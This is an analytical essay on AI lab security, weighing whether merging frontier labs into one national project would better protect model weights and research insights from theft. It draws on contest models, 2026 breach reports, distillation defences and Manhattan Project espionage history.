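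The two games do differ in how A should treat C. If the harm is private, C is a useful decoy, and A should not help it improve. If the harm is shared, A should offer C tools, advice and even money. Security chiefs at competing labs helped with the SL5 draft, but this is only weak evidence that they see the harm as shared, because they may also have wanted to influence a standard that could one day bind their labs.

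## Whether the least secure lab sets the level for all

The minimum rule assumes that a thief can get the same thing from any lab. This is nearly true for research methods that several labs know, but often false for weights, because one lab's best model may be months behind another's.

### The chance of at least one theft

Suppose five labs have equally valuable weights and a thief needs only one set. If lab $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of losing its weights in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft is

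$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_5).$$

If each lab's risk is 10 percent, this comes to $1-0.9^5$, or about 41 percent.

The formula describes a thief who attacks all five labs. A thief who can make only one attempt will choose the least secure lab, so the chance of a theft is that lab's $p$. The difference matters most when labs improve their security one at a time. In the table, each lab that improves cuts its risk from 10 percent to 1 percent.

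| Labs that have improved | Chance of a theft if the thief attacks all five | Chance if the thief attacks only the least secure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 10% |
| 1 | 35% | 10% |
| 3 | 21% | 10% |
| 4 | 14% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 1% |

If a thief has only one attempt, the first four labs to spend money on better security don't make a theft any less likely, because the thief can still attack the fifth. In that case the least secure lab alone sets the level for all. If the thief attacks every lab, each improvement helps, and the last helps somewhat more than the first. A top cyber power can probably attack every lab with operations of RAND's fourth class. But it can run so few operations of the fifth class that it might have to choose among the labs if they became secure enough to require one.

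Five independent attempts on a single project, each with a 10 percent chance of success, would also have a 41 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But five labs add variety in defences, since a second attack on the same project may well fail for the same reason as the first, while a second lab may have a weakness that the first lab fixed.

The risks of theft at real labs are not independent. If five labs each face a 10 percent risk and share a flaw, so that one technique works against all of them or none, the chance of at least one theft is closer to 10 percent than to the 41 percent that independent risks would give. A thief who has to divide a fixed budget among five targets also makes a weaker attempt on each.

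### A lagging lab's weights

How much a thief gains from stolen weights depends on what the thief already has. By Amodei's estimate, American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so China would gain little or nothing by stealing from an American lab that was a year behind the leader.

Suppose China's best model is nine months behind the leading American one, which belongs to Lab A. Lab B is three months behind A, and Lab C is eight months behind A and poorly defended.

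| Lab | Lead over China's best model | Chance that an attack succeeds | Average gain from one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 months | 5% | 0.45 months |
| B | 6 months | 10% | 0.60 months |
| C | 1 month | 40% | 0.40 months |

C is by far the least secure, but B is the best target. If C made itself impossible to rob, China's choice would stay the same. If B halved its risk, China would turn to A. (This counts every month of progress as equally valuable. A government that wanted only the very best model would lean further towards A.)

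The security level that matters is therefore that of the least secure lab near the frontier. Amodei describes the leading American companies as close together, so several labs will usually be in this group. A lab that falls far enough behind no longer counts, however poorly it protects its weights.

Outsiders can't always tell who is in the group, because a lab may not have released its best model. Anthropic's August assessment of the dangers of its own models, *Risk Report* (2026), covers an unreleased system called Model 2. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

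Model 2's lead depends on the measure. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August document, quotes Anthropic as calling it "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", the strongest model it was then offering to selected customers. On a broad index of capability, Model 2 is ahead by about a month of progress, though Mowshowitz guesses that this is too low. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. Stealing Model 2 instead of Mythos 5 would therefore bring little benefit to a thief who wanted a general assistant, but it might help a state that wanted to automate its AI research a lot. The state would first have to find out that Model 2 existed.

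### Published weights and foreign labs

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so security at other labs can't keep a thief below the level of the best published model. If that model is nine months behind the frontier, even perfect security at every American lab would keep a criminal gang at most nine months behind.

The gap may be smaller than that for some purposes. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5 because of its skill at hacking, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document, offers the opinion that freely available models such as GLM 5.3 are equally capable. If so, a gang that wanted a model for hacking could download one, and only a newer or unreleased model would be worth stealing.

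Foreign labs have a similar effect, because a single project would unite only the labs of one country or alliance, and a thief could still go elsewhere. Suppose a foreign lab has an equally good model and a 30 percent risk of having it stolen. If five American labs merged and cut their combined risk from 41 to 10 percent, a thief who attacked every lab would have a 37 percent chance of getting a model, down from 59 percent. A thief with only one attempt would choose the foreign lab before and after the merger, with a 30 percent chance of success either way.

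If the foreign lab is Chinese, this applies to every thief except China, which doesn't need to steal from its own companies. A merger that made American weights harder to steal could therefore do more to keep them from China than to keep equivalent weights from everyone else. This runs against Forethought's view that a single project is better at stopping weights from spreading to many actors than at stopping China, although Forethought was comparing how hard it would be for each to steal from the American project.

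### Methods that several labs know

The security of algorithmic insights depends more on the least secure lab than the security of weights does. If labs A and C both use a certain training method, a thief can learn it equally well from either, even if C's models are a year out of date because it has fewer chips or started later.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study how one developer can protect its own insights and do not cover industry-wide standards. Their findings still suggest that the least careful lab would be easy to steal from. They listed 44 techniques for stealing insights and asked experts how feasible each would be for RAND's five classes of attacker. The experts thought several were feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems, talking to former employees and tampering with the open-source software that labs build on. Such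 attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes, so they work best against the lab that makes the most mistakes.

Six of the 44 techniques only work for stealing insights. A spy can draw a researcher into conversation, read a screen over someone's shoulder or watch an office from outside, but none of these would get a terabyte of weights out of a building. A coding assistant with access to a lab's whole codebase may also show an employee something from a project they don't have permission to see.

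In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of its designs from a forum where employees discussed their work, according to CryptoSlate's account of a New York Times investigation. The intruder did not reach any code or the systems on which OpenAI builds its models, so the company lost insights but not weights. Executives told the staff that April but did not tell the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no connection to a foreign government.

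A lab that wants to do much better has to change how its people live and work. To reach one of RAND's levels for protecting insights, a lab has to meet the appropriate standard for weights and then add more measures.

| Insight level | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|
| 2 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it |
| 3 | Formal compartments, each with a list of authorised people; no personal devices for research |
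| 4 | Encryption between compartments; strict rules on foreign travel; staff report personal relationships; planted false information that helps trace a leak |
| 5 | No remote work on insights; living quarters on site; nobody works in more than one of the top compartments |

Suppose A adopts level 4 to protect a method that researchers at C, working at level 2, also know. A's staff have to ask about foreign holidays and declare their relationships, but a spy can still hear about the method from C's staff at a party. A therefore has even less reason to act alone to protect methods than to protect weights, where a lead in capability gives it something C doesn't have.

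Labs may also reach different levels of security because their security staff come from different professions. Experts from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the cost, while most experts from intelligence considered them essential against states. If one lab hires from the first profession and its rival from the second, both may think their precautions are sensible, but the rival's soundproof rooms will do little to protect methods the two labs share, because a state could steal them from the first lab.

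The least secure lab probably matters less for insights than it might seem, because a method that several labs know may not stay valuable for long. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time an insight stays valuable its shelf life, which ends when a better method replaces it or somebody else discovers it. If four American labs found a method independently within a few months of one another, Chinese labs will probably find it soon too, so stealing it would only get it to them a little sooner. A method that only one lab knows may be worth much more, but the other labs' security doesn't affect whether it gets stolen.

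The worst case is a method that was hard to discover but spread between labs when researchers changed jobs. If four labs have such a method, that isn't evidence that a fifth would discover it independently, and any of the four could leak it. Nobody outside the labs knows how many of their methods are like this.

Security no longer protects some insights once any lab sells a product that uses them. RAND's example is the idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Outsiders could see that such models existed and work out how to build their own.

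### Where the labs stand

The Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic on 4 December 2026, and *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main findings. Two people familiar with the matter said both companies were at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said neither was fully at SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the labs could do much more and should be required to.

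Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) attributes the standard to RAND but doesn't say who applied it. The objection is fair whoever made the assessments, since an outsider may miss a lab's undisclosed controls. An outsider may also miss vulnerabilities, so the true security level could be higher or lower than assessed.

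According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company designed its protections for model weights to stop criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. It excluded from scope sophisticated insiders and states that chain together previously unknown software flaws, adding that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. The report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, and a rule that machines run only approved programs. In the public version, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten without indicating which six.

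The company calls this set of protections ASL-3, a level on its own scale that differs from RAND's SL3, partly in how it treats insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote in its safety policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-controlled insiders from ASL-3. Before that, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. RAND's third class of attacker includes insiders as senior as a leading member of the research team. A lab could therefore meet Anthropic's standard and still fall short of SL3, which may be what "just below" refers to.

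The minimum rule depends on whichever lab near the frontier has the worst defences, but the Financial Times ratings cover only two companies. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies in general at roughly SL3. Thiergart's 2025 estimate was slightly lower. Google DeepMind planned to use SL2 for some dangerous models, but that plan is not a measurement of its security. In June 2024, The Washington Times reported that Gladstone AI had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies and had found pitiful security at some of the top labs, but this report is too old and too vague to use for ranking the labs.

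Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) assesses Meta's and xAI's written safety frameworks, which set out what each company will do if its models become dangerous. The index describes Meta's as relatively comprehensive but too late to take effect. It describes xAI's as covering few risks and not explaining what would happen if a model crossed one of its thresholds. A company's framework may not reflect how well it guards its weights, so these assessments can't fill in the missing security levels. Small labs' security is even harder to judge, but it affects the minimum level of weight security across labs only if their models are good enough to steal.

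If the two ratings are right, the least secure lab makes little difference to a leading state at present. A state that can defeat SL3 could probably steal from either company, so it would not need to look for a weaker target. The difference between labs matters more against criminals, since a syndicate that failed at an SL3 lab might succeed at an SL2 one. It would start to matter against states if one lab reached SL4 or SL5 and its close rivals did not. Like the first lab to improve in the table of five labs, that lab would have paid for security that mostly diverted thieves to a rival.

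### Break-ins in 2026

CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported in September 2026 that three researchers in India from Hacktron, a small security firm, had broken into OpenAI with the help of Claude. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, adds that they did it as part of a bug-hunting programme, in which outsiders look for flaws so that a company can fix them.

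The three people from a small firm who broke in fall somewhere between RAND's second and third classes of attacker, so their success looks bad for a company that is supposed to be near SL3. The break-in is only weak evidence about how easily someone could copy the weights, though, because a lab can leave a flaw in a product that millions of people use and still keep the weights behind separate controls. It is better evidence about how easily someone could steal insights, which an intruder may find in any system where employees write to one another.

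Anthropic had a different kind of breach in April. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic said it contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day, and that nobody had accessed weights or customer data.

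The contractors got in through a supplier's systems, without having to breach Anthropic's own. A single project would have the same weakness if it hired outside companies to label its data, while a lab that labelled its own data would avoid it. At least for access to a model's answers, the least secure organisation may be a supplier that doesn't build models.

None of this is enough to estimate $p$ for either company, because a foreign intelligence service that had copied a set of weights would try to hide it.

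### What guarding weights does not prevent

A competitor can acquire some of a model's abilities without breaking in anywhere, by training on the model's answers, a technique called distillation. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that Chinese AI companies were using distillation against American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

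Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations, from hacking to fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, a distillation case, involved the most capable models, the Fable and Mythos class. This makes some sense, since a competitor would want to distill the best model, even if a cheaper one is enough for fraud.

A distiller doesn't need a huge amount of material. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* defines a successful attack as collecting roughly 10,000 or more transcripts that produce a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology. About 50,000 people working for Anthropic's data suppliers had about 133 million exchanges with its models in the 11 months to April 2026. If each exchange counts as a transcript, a distiller could reach 10,000 by keeping one in every 13,000.

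Anthropic's main defence is to make the transcripts less useful for training other models. Customers see a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. The model also writes short passages between steps when it uses software tools, and a smaller model replaces many of these with shorter paraphrases. In Anthropic's tests, models trained on the altered transcripts improved much less at coding and hacking than models trained on the originals, but the results for biology were mixed. In August the defences covered only Fable 5, and the company described them as "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get round them.

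The least strict lab also sets the level of protection against distillation. A distiller banned by one lab can become a customer of another, so a lab's strict checks protect its own model but not the general level of ability that several labs sell. Suppose every lab notices a suspicious customer after 2,000 transcripts. With five labs, a distiller can collect 10,000 by opening one account at each. Collecting as many from a single project would take five accounts at the same company, whose security team would have a better chance of connecting them.

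A single project that sold access would therefore have some advantage in catching distillers. But any developer, whether a single project or one of several labs, would mostly avoid them by keeping its best model for internal use, as Anthropic has done with Model 2. The decision to sell access probably matters more than the number of sellers.

In its August report, Anthropic expected that stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation would make stealing weights more attractive, because the same abilities would be harder to get in other ways. A single project that sold nothing would remove the cheapest alternative, so competitors who had been buying answers would have more reason to steal the weights.

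## How attackers respond to a single target

Merging AI projects into one would affect how hard thieves try to steal a model, as well as how difficult it is to steal. Forethought warns that a single project "might motivate more serious attacks", and that these might come sooner, before its defences were ready. Whether more serious attacks could cancel out better defences depends on why anyone would want a single project's model more, and on how much more effort thieves put into stealing a more valuable model.

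### Is the prize really bigger?

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected in a comment on the essay that Hadshar and Davidson were comparing the two arrangements on the same date. On any given date, a merged project with everyone's chips would probably have a better model than a separate lab, so thieves would want it more. Shah would instead compare the arrangements at the same level of capability, because most of the dangers depend on what a model can do rather than when it is built. Thieves would then want either model equally, but the single project would guard its model better, so theft would be less likely.

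Suppose separate labs would build a model in 2030 and a merged project would build it in 2029. Shah's method compares the merged project in 2029 with the labs in 2030. The lost year still matters, but Shah counts it as a separate effect.

Hadshar accepted that the original argument was probably somewhat confused, but neither author gave it up. Davidson replied that the merger itself would alarm China. If the US government pooled all its resources to build AGI as soon as possible, China would try much harder to steal the weights than if private companies had built an equally capable model. Hadshar added that a merger would signal that AGI matters more than anything else and that the United States is out to dominate.

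Shah found this plausible, but thought it described China as copying its rival's priorities, or competing for the sake of it, rather than following its own interests. He suggested changing China's "incentive" to "motivation" in the essay, and Hadshar did so.

Self-interest could produce the same reaction, though. China can't see exactly what an American model can do, so an expensive merger would be evidence that the people who can see it are impressed. A government project might also put its model to military use sooner, which would make a copy more valuable to China even if the model were no more capable. Both reasons get weaker as China learns about AI's importance in other ways. They also depend on the purpose of the merger. Shah noted that a government might merge the labs to make AI safe, but Hadshar thought beating China was a much more likely reason.

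Good security could make a rival more desperate. The forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that losing the race to AGI is worse for a country that can't steal the winner's weights soon afterwards, which gives it more reason to race. Forethought makes a similar point about the United States, which would have less reason to race if China could easily steal whatever it built. A country that expects a rival's security to improve also has a reason to break in before that happens.

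Another commenter doubted that early attacks would matter much, since early models aren't dangerous and copying one wouldn't greatly speed up the thief's own work. Hadshar replied that China might get serious about theft sooner, which would leave less time to build defences, and wasn't confident that strong security would be in place before the models became dangerous. An early attack can also help the attacker later, because a spy whom China recruits in 2027 to steal a mediocre model may still be in place in 2029.

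### A contest between thief and guard

A simple contest shows how much bigger the prize would have to be. Suppose a thief makes an effort $a$, a defender makes an effort $d$, and the theft succeeds with probability $a/(a+d)$. If success is worth $V$ to the thief, in the same units as effort, the thief's expected profit is

$$V\frac{a}{a+d} - a.$$

One more unit of effort raises the expected prize by $Vd/(a+d)^2$ and costs 1. The thief stops when the two are equal, which means that $(a+d)^2 = Vd$. The thief's best effort and chance of success are therefore

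$$a = \sqrt{Vd} - d, \qquad p = 1 - \sqrt{d/V}.$$

If the prize is worth 20 and a single project has a defence of 5, the thief makes an effort of $\sqrt{100} - 5 = 5$ and succeeds half the time.

Now divide the same defence among five labs, so that each has 1, and suppose the thief needs only one of their models. If the thief spends $a$ on each lab, each keeps its weights with probability $1/(1+a)$, and with independent outcomes the thief's expected profit is

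$$20\left[1 - \frac{1}{(1+a)^5}\right] - 5a.$$

This is highest when $(1+a)^6 = 20$, so $a$ is about 0.65. The thief then has a 92 percent chance of stealing a model from at least one of the five labs, and spends 3.2 in total, down from 5.

A single project would be equally exposed only if $\sqrt{5/V}$ fell to 0.082, which requires a $V$ of about 737, or 37 times the original prize. The thief would then spend 56 on the single project, about 17 times as much as on the five labs.

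It's hard to see why China would value the merged project's model 37 times as much as a separate lab's. If it valued a stolen model by its lead in months, and a separate lab's best model were nine months ahead of China's, the merged project's would have to be more than 27 years ahead. A government might, however, value a decisive military advantage far more than this measure suggests. In this version of the contest, Shah's conclusion holds even if attackers have a large extra motive of the kind Davidson described.

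The earlier the single project finishes its model relative to its defences, the more likely the model is to be stolen. If the project had built only 3 of its planned 5 units of defence by then, the chance of theft would be 61 percent instead of 50.

### Why 37 is too high

The factor of 37 depends on the thief attacking all five labs at once and on each attack succeeding or failing independently. If one technique works against all the labs or none of them, a second attack doesn't improve the thief's chances, and a thief with only enough skilled people for one operation can't make a second attack. A thief who attacks a single lab with a defence of 1 succeeds 78 percent of the time, and the single project's prize then has to be only five times as big to erase the difference.

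The calculation also assumes that each lab has a fifth of the single project's defence. That is reasonable if defence consists of guards and security engineers, whom the labs would have to divide among themselves. But every lab can use some defences, such as better chips, without dividing them. If all defence were like this, each lab would be as well defended as the single project.

| Defence of each lab | Labs the thief attacks | Chance of at least one theft | How many times bigger the single prize must be to match it |
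|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | 92% | 37 |
| 1 | One | 78% | 5 |
| 5 | All five | 69% | 2.5 |
| 5 | One | 50% | 1 |

In the last row a merger gains nothing, so any increase in the prize makes the single project the worse choice. In the third row a prize 2.5 times as big would be enough, and that seems plausible for a national project. The richer-prize objection is therefore much stronger if separate labs can get good protection, and fairly weak if they can't.

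Some attacks take fewer resources with practice, which works against the labs. If the thief could develop one set of tools and reuse it on all five labs without spending more resources, and the outcomes remained independent, the 92 percent in the first row would rise to 98.

A state's best tools may be different, because an unknown software flaw can lose its value once a defender notices someone using it. A state will therefore save such a flaw for a target that is worth it. Suppose a state already has a tool that is as good as 10 units of effort but works only once. Using it against the single project raises the chance of theft from 50 to 67 percent. Using it against the five labs raises the chance only from 92 to 94 percent, because ordinary methods already work so well. The state gains about 8 by using the tool on the single project and about 3 by using it on a lab. If it could gain 5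 by saving the tool for some other target, it would use the tool on the single project but not on a lab.

The single project may also spend its defence budget badly. If it wastes half, the chance of theft rises from 50 to 65 percent. If the prize also triples, the chance reaches 80 percent, slightly higher than the chance five labs face from a thief who attacks only one.

Finally, a single project may offer a thief several targets. The F-35 fighter was a single American programme with more than $50 billion of intellectual property, and China stole many of the plans partly by targeting the less secure companies involved, according to the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. If a merged project kept the same weights at three sites and divided its defence of 5 among them, a thief who attacked all three would succeed 84 percent of the time. Most of the benefit of merging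 in the contest comes from having fewer places to defend, so a merger that only changes who owns the sites doesn't provide that benefit.

### When the defender can respond

A defender who expects heavier attack can spend more. In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) analysed a contest in which each side chooses how much effort to make, and the defender has to hold every front while the attacker needs to win only one. They found that having many fronts puts the defender at a considerable disadvantage, even if each front is easier to defend than to attack.

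*The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) gives formulas for how the defender's spending and the attacker's chance of success depend on the number of targets. Suppose that keeping a model safe is worth 100 to the defender and stealing it is worth 20 to the attacker. With one target, the defender spends about 14 and the attacker succeeds 17 percent of the time. With five targets, the defender spends 33 in total and the attacker succeeds 60 percent of the time. With seven, the defender's expected profit is zero, and one time in six the defender spends nothing.

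In Clark and Konrad's model, the attacker goes after every target, because a little effort always brings some chance of success. *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) models a contest without luck, in which whoever commits more force to a target always wins it. Both sides then have to be unpredictable, and the attacker never strikes more than one target when a single success is enough. With the same stakes of 100 and 20, the attacker leaves a single target alone 80 percent of the time and steals from it 10 percent of the time. With five targets, the attacker always strikes one of them and succeeds half the time.

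| Contest | Chance of theft, one target | Chance of theft, five targets | How many times bigger the single prize must be to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Konrad | 17% | 60% | 7.4 |
| Kovenock and Roberson | 10% | 50% | 5 |

When the defender can respond, a single target is still safer, but a prize five to seven times as big would erase the advantage. Both contests assume that one defender protects all the targets, as if a government were guarding the five labs. Labs that made their own decisions about defense would probably spend less on it.

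Kovenock and colleagues also tested the two theories on 96 students at Purdue University, who played attackers and defenders of four targets for money. Under Clark and Konrad's rules, the attackers should have attacked all four targets every time. They did so in less than a quarter of cases, and more than half the time they attacked at most one. The researchers suggest that people naturally concentrate on one target when one success is enough. Students are a poor substitute for an intelligence service, but the result is a reason to take the factor of five more seriously than the factor of 37.

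When the researchers also doubled the prize's value to the attackers, from 40 to 80, the attackers spent more and won more often, as both theories predict. The defenders, whose stake stayed at 200, spent less. This could be a problem for a single project if a merger made its model more valuable to China without convincing the people who set its security budget that they had more to lose.

Varian describes a contest in which a richer prize for the attacker has no effect until it passes a threshold, and then has a large one. The outcome depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If the defender gets more benefit for each unit of cost, the attacker gives up, and the defender makes just enough effort to deter an attack. If the attacker gets more, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking. If costs are equal and the defender has 100 at stake to the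 attacker's 20, raising the attacker's prize to 60 would change nothing, but raising it to 120 would start a fight.

### The same contest for a saboteur

Kovenock and Roberson also cover an attacker who has to win every target, such as a saboteur who wants to stop all of a country's frontier development. This attacker's best plan is to strike all the targets or none.

With the same stakes of 100 and 20, a saboteur would succeed against a single project 10 percent of the time, as a thief would. Against five labs, the saboteur would usually not attack and would succeed only 2 percent of the time. The defender would need hardly any force, since holding one randomly chosen lab would be enough. The richer-prize objection would therefore be much stronger if a merger frightened China into wanting to stop American AI rather than copy it. Separate labs would lose some of this protection if they all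 depended on the same power supply or cloud company.

### Cheaper attacks

AI is making some attacks easier. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far, which it built without deliberately planting a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

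| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |

Constantin (2026) reports these figures in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, and adds that the fastest run cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive had expected it to withstand attack for much longer. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the design, urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

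The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A frontier lab should also protect its weights better than a well-run company protects its files. The test therefore doesn't show the price of stealing a model, but it shows how quickly the price of a competent break-in is falling. In April, according to AISI, the best available model completed a much easier test network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

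In the simple contest, cutting the cost of attack to a tenth has the same effect as making the prize ten times larger. The next table shows the results for thieves who value success at 20 and can attack every lab.

| Arrangement | Chance of theft before | Chance of theft after |
|---|---|---|
| One project with a defence of 5 | 50% | 84% |
| Five labs with 1 each | 92% | 99% |
| One project with a defence of 20 | 0% | 68% |
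| Five labs with 20 each | 0% | 85% |

With weak defences, the single project's risk rises more, but only because the labs had little safety left to lose. With defences that had been just strong enough to make theft not worth trying, the labs' risk rises more. (If AI made each unit of defensive effort ten times as effective as well, the two changes would cancel out.)

AI lowers the cost of some attacks more than others, however. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39 percent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". If a single project could afford defences as hard to break as the Elite challenges and separate labs could not, cheaper attacks would for now mainly hurt the separate labs. AI agents also do little to lower the cost of recruiting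 an insider or tampering with a chip on its way to the data centre, and a state might have to do one of these to get into the best-defended site.

Cheap AI labour also lets a thief attack more labs at once. A team of human specialists who can manage only one operation has to choose one lab, and the risk of theft from the five weakly defended labs is then 78 percent. Agents that cost a few hundred dollars a run could try all five, which would raise the risk to 92 percent. Repeated attempts on a single project would probably gain the thief less.

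More thieves will be able to afford such attacks too. RAND gives its weakest class of attacker a budget of $1,000, which would pay for several runs like those in AISI's test. Such an attacker can't buy GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, but may not have to wait long for a model with published weights and similar skills. Earlier in 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, though it didn't predict whether they would match the latest jumps. Frontier models are also improving faster than AISI had expected. AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks they can complete doubles every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and that newer models have improved even faster.

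Easier attacks therefore probably hurt several labs more than a single project, as long as the best AI attackers can't defeat the project's defences. If they can, the single project loses the advantage that justified the merger, and China still has whatever extra motive to attack the merger gave it.

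## What past state-guarded programmes show

A single project would probably have more to spend on security than any one lab, but it would still have to spend it well. The United States has run programmes with most of the advantages people expect of a single AI project: one owner, vetted staff and state counterintelligence. The best known is the Manhattan Project, and Soviet spies stole the design of one of its bombs.

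### How the Army guarded the bomb

The historian Wellerstein (2013) found in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that the project was little more than paper plans in late 1942 but had 125,310 workers at its peak in June 1944. He estimates that about half a million people had worked on it by August 1945, because turnover was so high. Most of them built or ran the huge plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, had a couple of thousand workers at most.

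The US government put the Army in charge of the Manhattan Project partly because it expected the Army to keep the secret best. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, describes how General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, took control of its counterintelligence. The counterintelligence service had 11 branch offices across the country. Some of its agents worked undercover in laboratories and plants, while others posed as electricians, hotel clerks or gamblers to follow suspects.

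Groves also divided the project into compartments, and workers were supposed to stay in small teams that didn't discuss one another's work. Managers split up blueprints and spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that nobody could guess what the plants were for. A 1943 agreement between Los Alamos and the Chicago laboratory, which worked on reactors, listed the subjects their scientists could discuss and who could discuss them. To discuss the most sensitive subjects, somebody from Los Alamos had to go to Chicago.

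Many scientists hated these rules. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, partly because of them. Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb 18 months earlier if compartments had not kept people from piecing together what they knew. He strongly opposed the policy, so his estimate is probably high. But even a delay of a few months would erase a frontier lab's lead over its closest rivals.

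Groves relaxed security when it got in the way of building the bomb. In July 1943 he ordered a clearance for Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, although a counterintelligence officer had just concluded that Oppenheimer might still have links to the Communist Party. "Speed of accomplishment was paramount," Groves later wrote. He had no American competitor, but he feared that Germany was ahead.

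### What the spies took

Counterintelligence agents found about a hundred cases of espionage. In 1943 they caught employees of the Berkeley laboratory passing information to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco, and they stopped another leak there within a year or so. In April 1944 the FBI discovered a Soviet agent who had recruited several people at the Chicago laboratory. One of them, the chemist Clarence Hiskey, was a reserve officer, so the Army called him up and posted him to northern Canada. Nobody prosecuted him, because a trial would have revealed what he had been working on. The threat of prison, which Aschenbrenner counts among a state's advantages, is weaker when the state can't discuss the secret in court.

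The agents did much worse at Los Alamos, where they learned of the spying only after the war.

| Spy | Job | Information passed to the Soviet Union | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist on the British team at Los Alamos | The design of the plutonium bomb, with sketches | Arrest in Britain in 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Young physicist at Los Alamos | Progress on the plutonium bomb | FBI questioning in 1951; public in 1995 |
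| David Greenglass | Army sergeant and machinist at Los Alamos | Sketches of moulds for the bomb's explosive parts | Arrest in 1950 |
| Oscar Seborer | Soldier at Los Alamos | Bomb secrets of uncertain importance | Historians' confirmation in 2019 |
| George Koval | Soldier who monitored radiation at Oak Ridge and in Dayton, Ohio | How the project made polonium, which helped set off the bomb | Public in 2007, after his death |

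The arrests of 1950 followed from Venona, an Army programme that decrypted old Soviet telegrams. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Fuchs identified his courier, Harry Gold, from a photograph. Gold then implicated Greenglass, whose arrest led the FBI to Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. The telegrams also named Hall, but the government kept them secret for decades. The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* notes that Hall admitted spying only after their release in 1995. Some people have called Seborer the most damaging Los Alamos spy, but Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) argues that the laboratory's own documents suggest otherwise.

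Manhattan Project officials did not know how badly their security had failed. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes a page of the project's internal history, written in 1944, which claimed that quick action had kept spies from passing on "any substantial amount" of information. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, had been spying since before he came to America. A frontier lab's report today that it knows of no theft of its weights would be similarly weak evidence that none has happened.

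The number of known spies gives a very rough idea of how likely an insider is to leak. Wellerstein's figure for Los Alamos seems to leave out soldiers, so suppose that 4,000 people worked there, including them. Four spies in about two years is one leaker per 2,000 people a year, or 0.05 percent. That is five times the rate used earlier to illustrate the effect of head count. The true rate may have been higher, since some spies may have gone undetected. This rate may also be a poor guide to AI labs, because communism attracted many young scientists in the 1930s and 1940s, and the Soviet Union was an American ally during the war.

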